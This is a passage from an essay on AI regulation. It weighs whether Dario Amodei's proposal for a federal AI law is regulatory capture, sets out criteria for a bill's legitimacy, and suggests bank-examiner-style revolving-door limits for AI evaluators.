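The November essay answers part of the charge. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite, a single federal rule that overrides the states and protects anyone who follows it. Amodei also says nobody should trust self-regulation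 as a complete solution. His plan would let the federal government block Anthropic's models, even though that government had already pulled them from the market once and labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic could still gain from a threshold or testing method that suited its models, and legislators who relied on the company to explain the technology might not notice. But a bill is not illegitimate just because a company suggested it. Its legitimacy depends mainly on whether legislators heard from people who stood to lose from it, understood what they were approving, and could have refused.

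Congress could address Karpf's point about evaluators by adapting its rules for bank examiners. American law bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after leaving the regulator. Banks fund much of their own supervision, but through fees to the regulator, which hires and pays the examiners. The ban for AI evaluators could be longer if a year proved too short to offset the lure of a salary several times larger.
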